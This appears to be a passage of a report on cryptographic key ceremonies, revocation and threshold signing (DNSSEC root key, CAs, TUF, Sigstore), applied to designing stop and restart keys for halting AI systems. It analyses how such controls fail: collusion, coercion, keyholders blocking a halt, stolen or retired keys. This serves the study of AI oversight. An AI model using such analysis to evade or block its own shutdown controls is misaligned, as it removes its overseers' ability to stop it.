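Witnesses can confirm that people followed a script, but someone else has to check that the script is correct, preferably against every rule that applies. Appealing to the public is a weak check unless specific people are responsible for responding. The CA/Browser Forum has since drafted a ballot, SC103, which it lists as under discussion. The ballot would move the requirement into the forum's own rules, where checking software would be more likely to cover it.

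In an older case at Microsoft PKI Services, the software company's CA, the ceremony documents specified a field naming the policies that applied to each certificate, but the software left it out of the requests it generated for the new intermediates. At least two employees have to attend such a ceremony. They checked the first and third steps against documents written for each CA, but not the second step, in which the root signs the request. A witness therefore also has to compare the finished certificate with the script.

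### Revoking an intermediate

A CA's closest equivalent to an emergency stop is revoking an intermediate certificate after someone steals its key. Without revocation, the thief could issue a certificate for any bank or ministry, and browsers would accept it.

The Baseline Requirements give the CA seven days to revoke the intermediate once it has evidence that the key was stolen. The same deadline applies if someone has misused the certificate or the CA issued it in breach of the rules. When the stolen key belongs to a single website, the CA has only 24 hours, even though that theft is less dangerous. The forum gives no reason for the difference, but two obvious ones are that revoking an intermediate can break every website whose certificate depends on it, and that the CA has to bring out its root key to do it.

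Revoking an intermediate certificate requires the root key because a revocation is itself a signed statement. The CA adds the intermediate's serial number to a revocation list, and browsers accept that list from the issuer that signed the intermediate's certificate. If an intermediate signed its own revocation, a thief with its key could sign a list that left it out. Authorised staff must therefore travel to the root's location, open the safe, activate the hardware security module and sign a new list. They then carry the list to a server, and the CA must publish it within 24 hours of recording the revocation.

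A root can certify an online key in advance solely to sign messages about whether a certificate has been revoked. That key can announce a revocation while the root stays in its safe. But a thief who stole the online key could also report a revoked certificate as good, and the CA still has to publish its revocation list.

The faulty cross-certificates show how such a revocation goes in practice, though nobody had stolen a key. Taylor (2026), in *Let's Encrypt Is Down. Renewals Are Next*, gives the times:

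- **8 May 2026, 18:37 UTC:** Let's Encrypt announces that it is stopping all issuance.
- **8 May, about 21:05:** It resumes issuance, using intermediates under the old roots.
- **13 May, 20:32:** It closes the incident, having revoked the three cross-certificates and issued corrected ones.

Let's Encrypt didn't need a root key to halt issuance, because it could switch it off on its own servers. Issuance resumed after about two and a half hours. Revoking the old certificates and issuing corrected ones required signatures from both old roots, and the organisation finished that work about five days after the halt, within the seven allowed. Returning to the original plan took longer, because Let's Encrypt postponed its wider move to the new intermediates while it studied the effects of the reissue (*Upcoming Let’s Encrypt Profile Changes On May 13, 20th, and 27th*).

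This order of events suited an honest mistake. After a theft, a thief with a copy of the key could have kept signing even with the CA's servers switched off. Only the revocation, the slow part of the response, would have worked against him.

A CA can also revoke more certificates than it intended. In February 2026 the Chinese authority SHECA (2026) deliberately revoked some cross-certificates, and a bug in its management system then automatically revoked all the subordinate certificates of the CAs linked to them. The Baseline Requirements allow no quick remedy for a wrongful revocation. A CA may not suspend a certificate temporarily, and it may not remove an entry from a revocation list until after the certificate has expired. It has to issue a new certificate instead, which for an intermediate requires using the root again.

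CAs must rehearse for mass revocations every year, without revoking any certificate in active use. For its 2026 exercise, Let's Encrypt (2026) imagined that it had overlooked a rule change. It stopped issuing certificates in its test environment, corrected the imagined error, resumed issuance, and planned to revoke the affected test certificates and signal to clients that they should renew. The exercise covered only the online half of an emergency, since intermediates can revoke websites' certificates without anyone opening a safe to use the root key.

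### Four roles for software updates

A software repository is a server from which computers download programs and updates. If its operators sign everything with one key stored on that server, an attacker who breaks in can send malware with a valid signature to every user. If they keep the key offline, they have to fetch it for every update. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for secure updates, avoids this choice by dividing the power to sign among four roles.

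| Role | What it signs | Usual storage | How long a signed file usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys and threshold of every role, including its own | Offline, with several keyholders | Months or longer |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file on offer | Offline, often with several keyholders | Months |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current targets files | Online or offline | Days to months |
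| Timestamp | A pointer to the latest snapshot | Online, with one key | A day to a week |

The specification leaves the thresholds and expiry periods to each repository. Generally, roles that could do more damage require more people to sign and keep their keys further from the network. Files signed with the keys that are easiest to steal expire soonest.

A laptop that looks for an update starts from a copy of the root file that came with its software:

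1. It asks for the next version of the root file. It accepts a new version only if enough holders of the old root keys and enough holders of the new ones have signed it. It repeats this until there is no newer version, and then checks that the latest has not expired.
2. It fetches the timestamp file, checks the signature and expiry date, and refuses a version older than one it has already seen.
3. It checks that the snapshot matches the timestamp, and that the targets file matches the snapshot.
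4. It downloads the update and compares its hash with the one in the targets file.

An attacker who steals the timestamp key and controls the victim's connection can keep signing fresh timestamps for an old snapshot, which hides a security fix from the victim's laptop. This freeze attack works until one of the other files expires. If he also had the snapshot key, he could combine files from different releases that were not meant to be used together. To get malware or any other new program accepted, he would also need enough of the targets keys to sign a targets file.

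To revoke a stolen key in TUF, the root keyholders sign a new root file that omits it, instead of adding the key to a separate revocation list. Each computer picks up the change the next time it checks for updates. An attacker who controls the connection can hide the new root file, but only until the old one expires, so the expiry date protects users even if no message gets through. This requires the keyholders to sign a new root file at regular intervals, even if nothing has changed.

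### Sigstore's keyholders sign from home

Sigstore is an open-source project that lets programmers sign software without managing long-lived keys. It uses TUF to distribute its trust anchors, which include the root certificate of its CA and the public key of its signature log. The project streamed its first root ceremony live in June 2021. It gave a root key to each of five people from companies and universities and set the signing threshold at three.

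Each keyholder has a hardware token, which works like a hardware security module the size of a USB stick. The keyholders don't need to meet. A maintainer posts the proposed root file on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Each keyholder downloads the file, checks the changes, plugs in the token, enters a PIN and uploads a signature. Once the file has three valid signatures, the project can publish it. Automated software signs the timestamp with a key held by a cloud service.

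Signing takes each person a few minutes, but a round usually takes days because the participants live in different time zones and have other jobs. The equipment would allow three keyholders who were at their desks to finish within an hour. The root file lasts about six months, and the project begins the next round some weeks before it expires to allow for holidays and lost tokens.

A signing round on GitHub leaves a public record of who signed what and when. The record does not show how the tokens were kept or whether each keyholder read the file. Malware on a keyholder's laptop could display one file and send another to the token. An attacker would have to deceive three keyholders this way, each on a different machine, or corrupt the signing software they all use.

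### The gap before a revocation arrives

Even with the root key offline, a stolen working key remains dangerous until it expires or the machines that trust it receive notice of its revocation. That notice can arrive long after the deadlines for revocation.

The seven days for revoking an intermediate start only when the CA has evidence of the theft, and the thief may have been signing for months by then. Publishing the revocation list can take up to another day. Browsers may still rely on an older list after that. A CA need only renew its root's revocation list once a year if nothing changes, so a copy downloaded the day before the theft could look current for months. The Baseline Requirements do not oblige browsers to check revocation at all. Browser makers partly fill this gap by sending out their own lists of blocked intermediates, which also lets them act before the CA has opened its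 safe, though neither these lists nor revocation can undo what the thief has already done.

Expiry is more dependable because it doesn't require any message to arrive. CAs may leave short-lived website certificates out of revocation, and Let's Encrypt offers one that lasts six days. But the website must keep renewing it. Taylor estimates that six-day certificates are renewed about every two and a half days, which leaves an operator only a few days to spare if the CA stops issuing. The halt in May lasted two and a half hours, but a week-long halt would have taken every site with such a certificate offline unless its operator had found another CA.

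## What does splitting a key among several people protect against, and what does it cost in speed?

ICANN claims that a dishonest group has less than a one-in-a-million chance of controlling the DNSSEC root key. This relies on an assumption in its practice statement that 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest. ICANN doesn't publish the calculation, but a reader can reconstruct most of it. The same formula gives the chance that enough keyholders will answer an urgent call. Requiring more keyholders lowers both probabilities.

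### Reconstructing the one-in-a-million claim

Suppose each of n keyholders is dishonest with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k of them are dishonest is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. To get the probability that at least m are dishonest, add up this expression for every k from m to n.

Switching on the hardware security module takes three of the seven Crypto Officers. If each officer independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the probability that exactly three are dishonest is 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or 0.00356, where 35 is the number of ways to choose three people out of seven. Adding the cases with four to seven dishonest officers gives about 0.0038, or one in 266, which is much higher than one in a million.

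A plot also needs a dishonest controller for each of the two safes. Each safe has two controllers, and the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. Multiplying the 0.0038 by 0.0975 twice, once for each safe, gives about 3.6 in 100,000.

Collusion also requires a dishonest administrator and a dishonest witness. The practice statement doesn't say how many people are qualified for either role. If we assume two of each, the chance of collusion is about 3.4 in 10 million, and ICANN's claim holds. With three of each, the chance is 7.3 in 10 million and the claim still holds, but with four of each it rises to 1.2 in a million and the claim fails. Training more staff therefore makes collusion slightly more likely, though it also makes ceremonies easier to schedule. The key is also kept at two sites. If each site has its own set of people, the chance of collusion at either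 one is nearly double these figures, and ICANN's claim would fail with only three administrators and three witnesses per site.

The recovery route is much safer. The probability that five of the seven share holders are dishonest is about 6 in a million, which is above ICANN's limit. But they would also need an administrator, a witness and a controller to help them reach the encrypted copies. With two people in each of those roles, the combined probability is about 6 in a billion.

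However, the administrator, the witness and both controllers could bypass the officers by drilling open their deposit boxes. With two people available for each role, the chance of finding a conspirator for all four is 0.0975⁴, or 9 in 100,000, about 90 times ICANN's limit. ICANN's estimate counts the officers because the rules require them to be there, but drilling the boxes would let the others proceed without them. The drilling would leave traces, so the one-in-a-million figure is better read as an estimate for misuse that looks like a normal ceremony.

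ICANN used the same 5% in the 2020 edition, again without giving a source. Assuming 1% instead would cut the calculated chance of three dishonest officers by a factor of about 110. The formula also treats all dishonest people as members of the same plot, although they would have to find one another without alerting an honest colleague. This makes the estimate too high, but other assumptions, above all independence (discussed below), make it too low.

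### What a stolen share is worth

The probability p can also stand for the chance that someone steals a keyholder's credential. How much one stolen credential helps the thief depends on how the key is divided. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a draft report from the US standards agency NIST, describes a method for RSA signatures that can be tried with the small key from the first section.

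That key used 7 as the private number and 33 as the divisor, and its signature on the message 5 was 14. Split the 7 into three shares, 1, 2 and 4. Each keyholder raises 5 to the power of their own share and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 5, 25 and 31. Somebody then multiplies the three results to get 3,875, whose remainder is 14. This is the same signature as before, and nobody had to put the 7 back together to produce it. Whoever split the 7 did know it, although NIST notes that keyholders can also create the shares jointly, without such a person. (Real shares are random and about as long as the key.)

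The keyholders can also replace their shares without changing the public key, so the machines that store the trust anchor need no update. They might switch to 3, 3 and 1, which still add up to 7. A thief who copied one share before the switch and two after it doesn't have a matching set. If the keyholders replace their shares regularly, an attacker has to steal enough of them between one replacement and the next.

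In this example, all three keyholders must take part. Stealing two shares doesn't reveal the key, but no signature can be made if one keyholder doesn't take part. NIST uses it to warn that splitting a key can make it more secret but less available.

A threshold does not protect against a replayed order, which already carries all the signatures it needs, or against keyholders who are deceived about what they sign.

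### Seven keyholders and five minutes

Now suppose that a stop order has to go out within five minutes and that each keyholder answers in that time with probability 0.6. The 0.6 is illustrative, but it might be realistic for people who carry a pager but also sleep, drive and sit in meetings. The formula is the same as before, with 0.6 in place of 0.05.

| Keyholders required | Chance that enough are dishonest (5% each) | Chance that enough answer in five minutes (60% each) |
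|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 0.30 | 0.998 |
| 2 of 7 | 0.044 | 0.981 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.0038 | 0.904 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.00019 | 0.710 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.000006 | 0.420 |
| Full DNSSEC combination, with two administrators and two witnesses | 0.0000003 | 0.45 |

In the three-of-seven row, the call fails if nobody answers (0.0016), only one person answers (0.0172) or only two do (0.0774). These probabilities add up to 0.096, so the call succeeds with a probability of 0.904. The last row also requires at least one of two people to answer in each of four roles. The probability of that is 0.84 per role, so the overall probability of success is 0.84⁴ × 0.904, or about 0.45.

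Requiring two keyholders instead of one slows the response very little and removes most of the risk of collusion. Requiring a fourth and fifth slows it much more, and with five of seven, a justified order would fail more often than not. The full DNSSEC combination would also fail more than half the time, even if everyone who answered could get to the building. If each person answered with probability 0.9, however, the full combination would be reachable 96% of the time.

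The table assumes that one key is enough to stop the system. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to halt AI agents, points out that when control is distributed and no party can effectively halt a system alone, the parties have to coordinate. If a model runs at three cloud companies, each with its own three-of-seven stop key, all three groups have to answer to stop it. The chance of that is 0.904³, or about 0.74. With one-of-seven keys it would be 0.995.

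### Putting a price on each failure

Emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants can fail in the same two ways. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish a system that does not act when needed from one that acts when not needed. These failures correspond to missed stops and wrongful stops, though in a plant the usual cause is a faulty sensor or valve rather than a dishonest person.

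*Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), a note by the safety consultancy Kenexis, describes a device that fails to act on 3.3% of demands. With two such devices, either of which can shut the plant down, a shutdown is missed only if both fail, which happens on roughly 0.1% of demands if they fail independently. But either device can also cause a false shutdown, so false shutdowns become about twice as frequent. Kenexis calls this the "safe" arrangement because it prioritizes avoiding missed shutdowns.

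Plant engineers' rules require them to state how many false shutdowns to expect, but according to Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, many of them concentrate on missed shutdowns and are unfamiliar with the false shutdown rate. Root key custodians have concentrated on the opposite failure, misuse of the key. ICANN estimates the chance of collusion, but its practice statement gives no estimate of the chance of assembling seven people at short notice. ICANN hardly needs that second estimate, because it plans its ceremonies months ahead, but the custodians of a stop key need both.

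With both, the choice of threshold becomes a matter of cost:

expected cost = (cost of a wrongful stop × its probability) + (cost of a missed stop × its probability)

For simplicity, this example assumes that one genuine emergency occurs during the keyholders' term, and that any dishonest group large enough to use the key will misuse it. In the first system, a training run, a wrongful stop wastes some computing time (harm score 5) and a missed stop lets a dangerous model keep running (100). Hospitals depend on the second system, so a wrongful stop (100) is worse than a missed one (20). All four scores are invented, and only their ratios matter.

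| Threshold | Expected cost for the training run | Expected cost for the hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | **1.7** | 30.2 |
| 2 of 7 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 3 of 7 | 9.6 | **2.3** |
| 4 of 7 | 29.0 | 5.8 |
| 5 of 7 | 58.0 | 11.6 |

The best threshold is one of seven keyholders for the training run and three of seven for the hospital system, with the same people and the same response times. If emergencies are rare, the harm from a missed stop has to be multiplied by the chance of an emergency, which favours a higher threshold. At a 10% chance, the best threshold for the training run rises to two of seven.

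It isn't necessary to know the costs precisely. Raising the threshold from m to m + 1 makes a difference in only two situations. It prevents a wrongful stop if exactly m keyholders are dishonest, and it causes a missed stop if exactly m answer. The higher threshold is therefore worthwhile only if the first probability times the cost of a wrongful stop exceeds the second times the cost of a missed one. With the numbers used here, that gives the following ranges:

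- One keyholder is best if a missed stop costs more than about 15 times as much as a wrongful one.
- Two are best from there up to the point where a wrongful stop costs 1.9 times as much as a missed one.
- Three are best if a wrongful stop costs between 1.9 and 54 times as much.
- Four are best between 54 and about 1,550 times.

The ratio of harms must grow by a factor of 28.5 to justify each additional keyholder, so people who disagree strongly about the harm of a wrongful stop could still agree on the threshold.

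### Why restarting can need more people

With a restart key, acting wrongly is worse than acting late, the reverse of a stop key. A wrongful restart sets a dangerous training run going again (a loss of 100), while a late restart leaves a harmless one idle (a loss of 5). With the same seven people and five minutes, the best threshold is three people for restarting, compared with one for stopping.

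But a restart seldom has to happen within five minutes. If the keyholders have a day, perhaps 95% of them will answer. The best threshold is then five of seven, though four is almost as good. With five, the chance that too few answer is 0.0038, and the chance that enough are dishonest is 6 in a million. Swapping the harms of these two failures raises the threshold from one to three in this example, and the extra time raises it from three to five.

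Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, takes this asymmetry further. In his design for AI agents, software halts an agent without any signature when a measure of its behaviour drifts too far from a baseline. If the drift persists, lifting the halt requires a named person to sign a record of the evidence, the decision and the reasons for it. An operator can require several such signatures, and for a majority rule Fernandez proposes a formula that gives five of seven.

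His tests covered 7,000 simulated decisions. When the rule required two signatures, the software rejected every attempt that had only one signature, included a forged second signature, or counted the same person twice. The tests confirm that the program enforces its threshold, but they don't measure how often two keyholders would collude, a risk his design leaves to the operator.

The opposite policy, doing nothing without a quorum, is cautious when the action is to launch or restart something. When the action is a halt, waiting for a quorum leaves the hazard in place. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), which proposes that several AI modules vote on safety decisions, describes waiting for a quorum as conservative, but it does recognise the trade-off for alarms. Acting on one module out of five catches the most hazards but lets a single faulty module trigger a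 stop, while requiring three of five may miss a hazard that only one specialised module can detect.

### More keyholders, or unequal ones

Adding keyholders can improve both speed and protection. With twelve keyholders and a threshold of four, the probability that at least four answer within five minutes is 0.985, and the probability that at least four are dishonest is 0.0022. Both figures are better than with seven keyholders and a threshold of three. The five extra keyholders must be as honest and as available as the first seven, and someone has to vet them, equip them and replace their lost tokens.

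The number of keyholders matters as well as the proportion who must sign. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) treats two of three and four of six as the same scheme to simplify the mathematics, but acknowledges that they may differ in practice. Under the binomial formula, the chance that enough keyholders are dishonest to meet the threshold is 0.0073 for two of three and 0.00009 for four of six, while the chance of reaching enough keyholders within five minutes falls from 0.65 to 0.54.

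Ray and Saraswathi find that better security against theft calls for a higher threshold, which seems to contradict the figures above. In their model, a bitcoin owner can lose his coins to a thief or by losing his own keys. In the hospital example, better security calls for a lower threshold, which would fall from three to two if only 1% of keyholders were dishonest. The results differ because the models represent security differently. Ray and Saraswathi assume that a thief always succeeds at a threshold of zero, and that better security makes his chances fall faster as the threshold rises, so each step up adds more protection. In the binomial model, more honest people leave fewer dishonest ones to guard against, so each step adds less. The binomial model seems closer to a stop key with a handful of named keyholders. Ray and Saraswathi also find that the best threshold usually falls over time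 as owners lose keys, unless attackers gain access much faster than owners lose it. A stop key's managers could replace lost credentials instead of lowering the threshold.

Keyholders don't need equal weight, either. *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) compared every possible rule for small sets of keys, each of which could be lost, leaked to an attacker or stolen outright. For three keys, requiring any two was the best rule in many settings, but other rules did better when the keys carried different risks. If two keys each have a 5% chance of loss and a 5% chance of a leak, and the third is never lost but leaks 10% of the time, the best rule is to require the third key and either of the others. This rule fails 1.22% of the time, compared with 1.45% for requiring any two of three keys that all have the same risks as the first two.

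A safety desk staffed around the clock resembles that third key, because somebody is always there but many people have access. Suppose the desk answers with probability 0.99, is compromised with probability 0.10, and needs the agreement of any one of six keyholders. The probability that the order goes out in time is then about 0.986, and the probability that a wrongful order could go out is about 0.026. Under a plain two-of-seven rule, these probabilities are 0.981 and 0.044, so the unequal rule is better on both measures, provided that the desk is that reliable.

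### When keyholders fail together

All these results depend on the keyholders failing independently. Eyal makes the same assumption and leaves its most obvious exception, two employees of one company defecting together, to future work.

A small chance that one event compromises every keyholder can dominate the total risk. Suppose that chance is 1% for seven keyholders, for example because their common employer pressures them or because they all use the same faulty token. The chance of a wrongful stop is then at least 1%, whatever the threshold. For a five-of-seven rule, that is more than 1,600 times the figure in the table. ICANN's claim is even more vulnerable, because with two administrators and two witnesses at one site, a shared cause with a probability of just one in a million would break it. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the claim is best taken as a check on the number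 of people, not a forecast.

Shared habits affect speed in a similar way. Suppose all seven keyholders live in California and answer with probability 0.8 during 16 waking hours and 0.2 during 8 hours of sleep. The average is still 0.6, but at least three of the seven answer in time on only 71% of occasions, compared with 90% if the probability were 0.6 at all hours. At night the figure is 15%, so an attacker who can choose the hour will attack then. If the keyholders are spread around the world so that only two or three are asleep at any moment, the figure stays between about 90% and 96%.

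Spreading keyholders across countries also helps protect against coercion. A court or security service can compel the people within its reach, however honest they are. The binomial formula is of little use here, because the coercer selects keyholders deliberately. Protection depends on whether any one authority can reach m of them. The same test applies to employers. If four of seven keyholders work for the developer, the developer in practice controls a three-of-seven stop key.

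The opposite danger is that keyholders refuse to take part. If a key needs m of its n keyholders, any n − m + 1 of them can block its use. For a restart key that needs five of seven, any three keyholders could keep a halt in force indefinitely, and so could an authority that controlled them. The people who set the thresholds therefore have to consider who could gather enough keyholders to block a key, as well as who could gather enough to use it.

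Some keyholders may refuse to sign because they honestly disagree with the halt. If each keyholder who answers agrees to a justified halt with probability 0.8, the chance of getting three signatures from seven people within five minutes falls from 0.90 to 0.74. If only one signature is needed, the chance falls from 0.998 to 0.990. Disagreements won't be independent, since the keyholders will probably look at the same evidence. If the evidence is ambiguous, most of them may hesitate together, and if it is a convincing false alarm, requiring three signatures gives little more protection than requiring one. Requiring several signatures protects against bad judgement only to the extent that the keyholders have separate information or separate reasons to doubt the evidence, and in five minutes they may have neither.

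## How quickly can a ceremony-held key be used or replaced in an emergency?

In an emergency, IANA aims to resume signing the root of the Domain Name System within two days. Replacing the root key takes much longer, because resolvers across the internet have to accept the new one, and those that update automatically wait 30 days before they do. The latest planned replacement key began signing on 11 October 2026, 21 months after IANA added it to the root zone.

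### Thirty days' notice or 48 hours

Under its own policy, IANA must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. ICANN sets shorter limits for emergencies in its practice statement.

| Event | What the operator undertakes to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the KSK, or may have done | Generate and publish an interim trust anchor | 48 hours |
| The operator permanently loses the KSK | Generate a new one, then give resolver operators time to install it | 48 hours, then at least 30 days |
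| A disaster closes a key facility | Restore essential operations | 48 hours |
| A disaster closes a key facility | Recover fully at the other site | One week |
| A top-level domain such as .org can't produce valid signatures | Remove the root zone's entry for that domain's key, if its manager asks | 48 hours |

Essential operations include communicating with the public, receiving Verisign's signing requests, generating keys, signing, and publishing a trust anchor.

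IANA needs 30 days to arrange a ceremony, but ICANN plans to replace a lost key much faster. Staff would generate the new key at the ceremony where they discover the loss, or at another within 48 hours. If ICANN can't arrange that, it must still generate an interim key by the deadline, without the full ceremony. After a theft, the interim key may only have to serve until a scheduled ceremony produces a permanent successor. The practice statement doesn't specify how staff would generate an interim key or which outsiders would watch.

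Signing would take little of the 48 hours. At the three ceremonies of 2026 described above, the participants produced the first signature about two hours after the advertised start. In an emergency, the security team would first have to assess the situation and draw up a plan. After a theft, both a policy committee and IANA's executives would have to approve the plan. The Crypto Officers might also have to travel. A limit of 48 hours is tight for all this, but OpenAI allows only about an hour between the first flag and a pause.

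ICANN tests its recovery plans regularly but has never had to replace the KSK in an emergency. Both replacements so far were planned years ahead.

### Why the root zone can wait

The root zone can tolerate such slow access to its key because Verisign always has signatures made in advance. If the officers arrived at a ceremony and found the key gone, the root zone would keep working for at least 33 days, the minimum gap between a ceremony and the quarter its signatures cover. ICANN doesn't explain the number, but it fits the plan for a lost key, which allows two days to generate a new one and 30 days' notice to resolver operators, leaving one day to spare.

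The real margin is usually wider. IANA held ceremony 62 on 12 August 2026, 50 days before the new quarter. The last signature for the old quarter would have expired around 10 October, so Verisign could have operated without new signatures for about 59 days.

This works because the KSK signs statements of which keys will be in use and when, and everyone knows that months ahead. A halt order usually responds to something nobody foresaw, so the holders of a stop key can build a similar stock of signed orders only if they are willing to word them in general terms.

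The stock also doesn't help if someone steals Verisign's current zone signing key (ZSK), because the signatures in it cover key sets that list the stolen key. Verisign then needs new key sets, which only the KSK can sign. ICANN promises to support an emergency change of the ZSK but sets no time limit for its part. The 21-day limit on signatures restricts the damage only if the thief has no unpublished signatures. If he has some, he can present them to victims one after another until the last expires, up to 180 days after the ceremony.

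IANA doesn't need the KSK to respond to a failure further down the chain. If .org's signatures stop working, its manager can ask IANA to remove the root zone's entry for .org's key. Resolvers then treat .org as an unsigned domain, so its names work again but without protection against forgery. A stop key has no such fallback, because machines that stopped checking signatures would either accept orders from anyone or accept none.

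### The jammed safe and the pandemic

In February 2020, IANA postponed a ceremony in El Segundo for several days because one of the safes would not open and a locksmith had to drill it. Verisign didn't need the new signatures until 1 April, so the root zone was unaffected. If the safe had held the only cards that could activate a stop key, the delay could have prevented operators from stopping an AI in time.

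The pandemic caused a longer interruption. The outside volunteers could not travel in 2020 or 2021, and face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022, according to ICANN's slides at NOG.FI, a forum for Finnish network operators. In April 2020 a small group of staff did the physical work in El Segundo while Crypto Officers, who had already handed over their deposit box keys, followed by video. The staff produced signatures for three quarters instead of one so that nobody would have to meet again until early 2021.

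The last of those signatures would have expired in about the second week of April 2021, almost a year after the ceremony and roughly twice the 180-day limit. IANA had amended its policy on 7 April 2020 to cover such cases, but it added rules on how to store the extra signatures and which managers must approve them only on 4 November, after the ceremony.

Under the present rules, described earlier, executives at IANA and Verisign approve the extra signatures, and IANA holds each set back until it comes within the 180 days. IANA would have released the set for the first quarter of 2021 in mid-October 2020, so a thief who broke into Verisign that summer would not have found it.

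When the officers handed over their deposit-box keys, they gave up their physical veto. An officer in the room can stop the ceremony by withholding his key, but an officer on a video link can only object on the record, because the staff already have what they need to go on. The April ceremony relied instead on cameras, numbered bags and published records, which make misuse easier to detect but no harder to carry out.

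Under its general rules for such exceptions, ICANN may depart from the normal controls after declaring a disaster, but only as far as signing requires. It must properly record who had custody of what, restrict sensitive work to trusted people, and document and announce the changes. IANA's management has to consent, but the outside officers, who are there partly to keep management in check, have no formal say in when management may act without them. A stop key's custodians could avoid this weakness by agreeing on the emergency procedure with the outside keyholders in advance.

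### The 30-day wait

Huston (2026), in *Rolling the Root Key*, explains why replacing the root key is harder than replacing any other key in the DNS. Every other zone has a parent that can vouch for its new key. The root has no parent, so the old root key has to vouch for the new one. An internet standard called RFC 5011 lets resolvers make the change automatically:

1. IANA adds the new public key to the root's key set and signs the set with the old KSK.
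2. A resolver checks the signature against its trust anchor, notes the new key and starts a timer.
3. The resolver keeps fetching the key set. If it receives a validly signed set without the new key, it forgets that key and has to start again.
4. After 30 days, the resolver accepts the new key as a trust anchor, provided it has seen the key in at least two valid sets.
5. Some time later, IANA marks the old key as revoked and signs the set with both keys. The resolver stops trusting the old key at once.

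The wait is meant to stop a thief who gains use of the KSK from making resolvers accept a key of his own. Without it, one afternoon's use would be enough, and resolvers would go on trusting the thief's key after IANA had replaced the stolen one. With the wait, he would have to keep control of the infrastructure for over a month, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). During that time he would also have to keep every genuine key set from reaching the resolvers he was targeting, since a single one would reset the timer.

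The wait delays IANA just as much. If IANA discovers a theft on day 0 and publishes an interim trust anchor on day 2, resolvers that update automatically will accept the new key on day 32 at the earliest, and until then they will still trust the stolen one. Revoking the stolen key immediately would leave those resolvers with no trust anchor. Operators can install the interim key by hand within minutes of hearing about it, and software makers can send it out in an update, but many operators won't hear about it. ICANN expects the automatic method to help only "in favorable circumstances". One obvious reason is that the thief can also sign key sets, and a resolver can't tell the thief's signature from IANA's.

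Losing the key is worse in one respect, because the old key can no longer be used to authenticate the new one. Every operator has to install the replacement some other way during the 30-day notice period, and ICANN warns that a resolver without it will stop working. The plan's last step is to mark the lost key as revoked, but in the routine procedure that requires a signature made with the key being revoked. ICANN doesn't explain how to produce that signature without the key.

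A spare key that resolvers already trust would shorten both emergencies. The current KSK, KSK-2024, was such a spare for 20 months, from the end of its waiting period on 10 February 2025 until it began signing. ICANN chose the long overlap partly so that it could switch sooner if necessary. If someone had stolen the old key in June 2026, IANA could have switched to KSK-2024 in perhaps four days. Producing the signatures would have taken up to two days, and resolvers would have taken up to two more to discard the old key set from their caches. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, leaving resolvers with only one trust anchor until ICANN introduces another.

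A stop key's designers could install a spare trust anchor on every machine from the beginning and keep its private key in a different building with different keyholders. This would add a second key that someone could steal, but recovering from a theft or loss would take days instead of weeks.

### Three keys in sixteen years

ICANN intends to replace the KSK after five years of service. The first two keys each lasted eight.

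IANA generated the second root key in 2016 and planned to start using it on 11 October 2017. APNIC's *The uncertainty of measuring the DNS* (2018) recounts how ICANN suspended the change in September 2017. According to the slides at NOG.FI, ICANN did so because "noisy metrics" kept it from telling how many resolvers were ready. It made the change on 11 October 2018, exactly a year late.

The new key was due for replacement in 2021, but the pandemic prevented the preparations. In 2023, IANA generated a successor, KSK-2023, but abandoned it because the hardware security modules were reaching the end of their supported life. No resolver trusted KSK-2023 yet, so the only consequence was a delay of about a year. IANA generated KSK-2024 in 2024.

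These delays did no known harm because nobody had stolen or broken the old key. ICANN can also reverse a planned change until it revokes the old key, which is why IANA prepared alternative signatures at ceremony 62. After a theft, ICANN could not wait for better data and would have to replace the key no matter how many resolvers were unprepared.

Long intervals between key changes also create problems. Huston recommends replacing keys regularly because this gives an attacker less time to break each one and keeps staff familiar with the procedure. If the root key changes only once in eight years, manufacturers can sell devices with a permanently installed trust anchor, and customers may not notice the fault until the key changes.

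IANA kept the root zone supplied with signatures throughout the pandemic by relaxing its rules for a few hours at a time, but the disruption put it five years behind in replacing the key. The custodians of a stop key should expect the same pressure to delay replacement, because until someone steals the present key, keeping it usable will always seem more urgent than preparing the next one.

### Counting the resolvers that are ready

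Before changing the key, ICANN wants to know how many resolvers have accepted the new one. Some resolvers report which trust anchors they hold by including short identifying numbers in their queries to the root servers. According to Huston, up to 90% of these resolvers had KSK-2024 by March 2025, and most of them had added it exactly when the 30 days ended. By July 2026, ICANN put the figure at more than 95%.

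These percentages are shares of reporting resolvers, not of users. One resolver may serve a single laptop or millions of people, so the remaining 5% could represent almost nobody or a country's largest internet provider.

Huston therefore also tried to count users. He and his colleagues at APNIC, the registry for internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, place online advertisements that make a user's browser look up specially constructed names. A resolver that supports the test answers a query for one of these names normally if it has the new key, and returns an error if it doesn't. In April 2026, fewer than 20% of the users whose resolvers check signatures appeared to have resolvers with the new key. When the team added another name to make the test stricter, 12% clearly had resolvers with the key, 7% clearly didn't, and the results for the rest were unclear.

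Huston thought his result was improbable and explained how it might be wrong. When a device receives an error, it often asks a different resolver, and if that one answers, the error doesn't show up in the data. The changeover in October supported his doubts, because there were none of the enormous outages that would have occurred if most of these users had lacked the new key.

Two careful methods gave figures of over 90% and under 20% for what sounds like the same thing. Operators had to change the key to learn how many resolvers were ready.

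In March 2025, about 0.5% of reporting resolvers still trusted the first KSK, which IANA had revoked in 2019. Huston suspects that software packages still contain it. Machines that still trusted a retired stop key would obey halt orders from anyone who had secretly copied it years earlier.

### What happened on 11 October 2026

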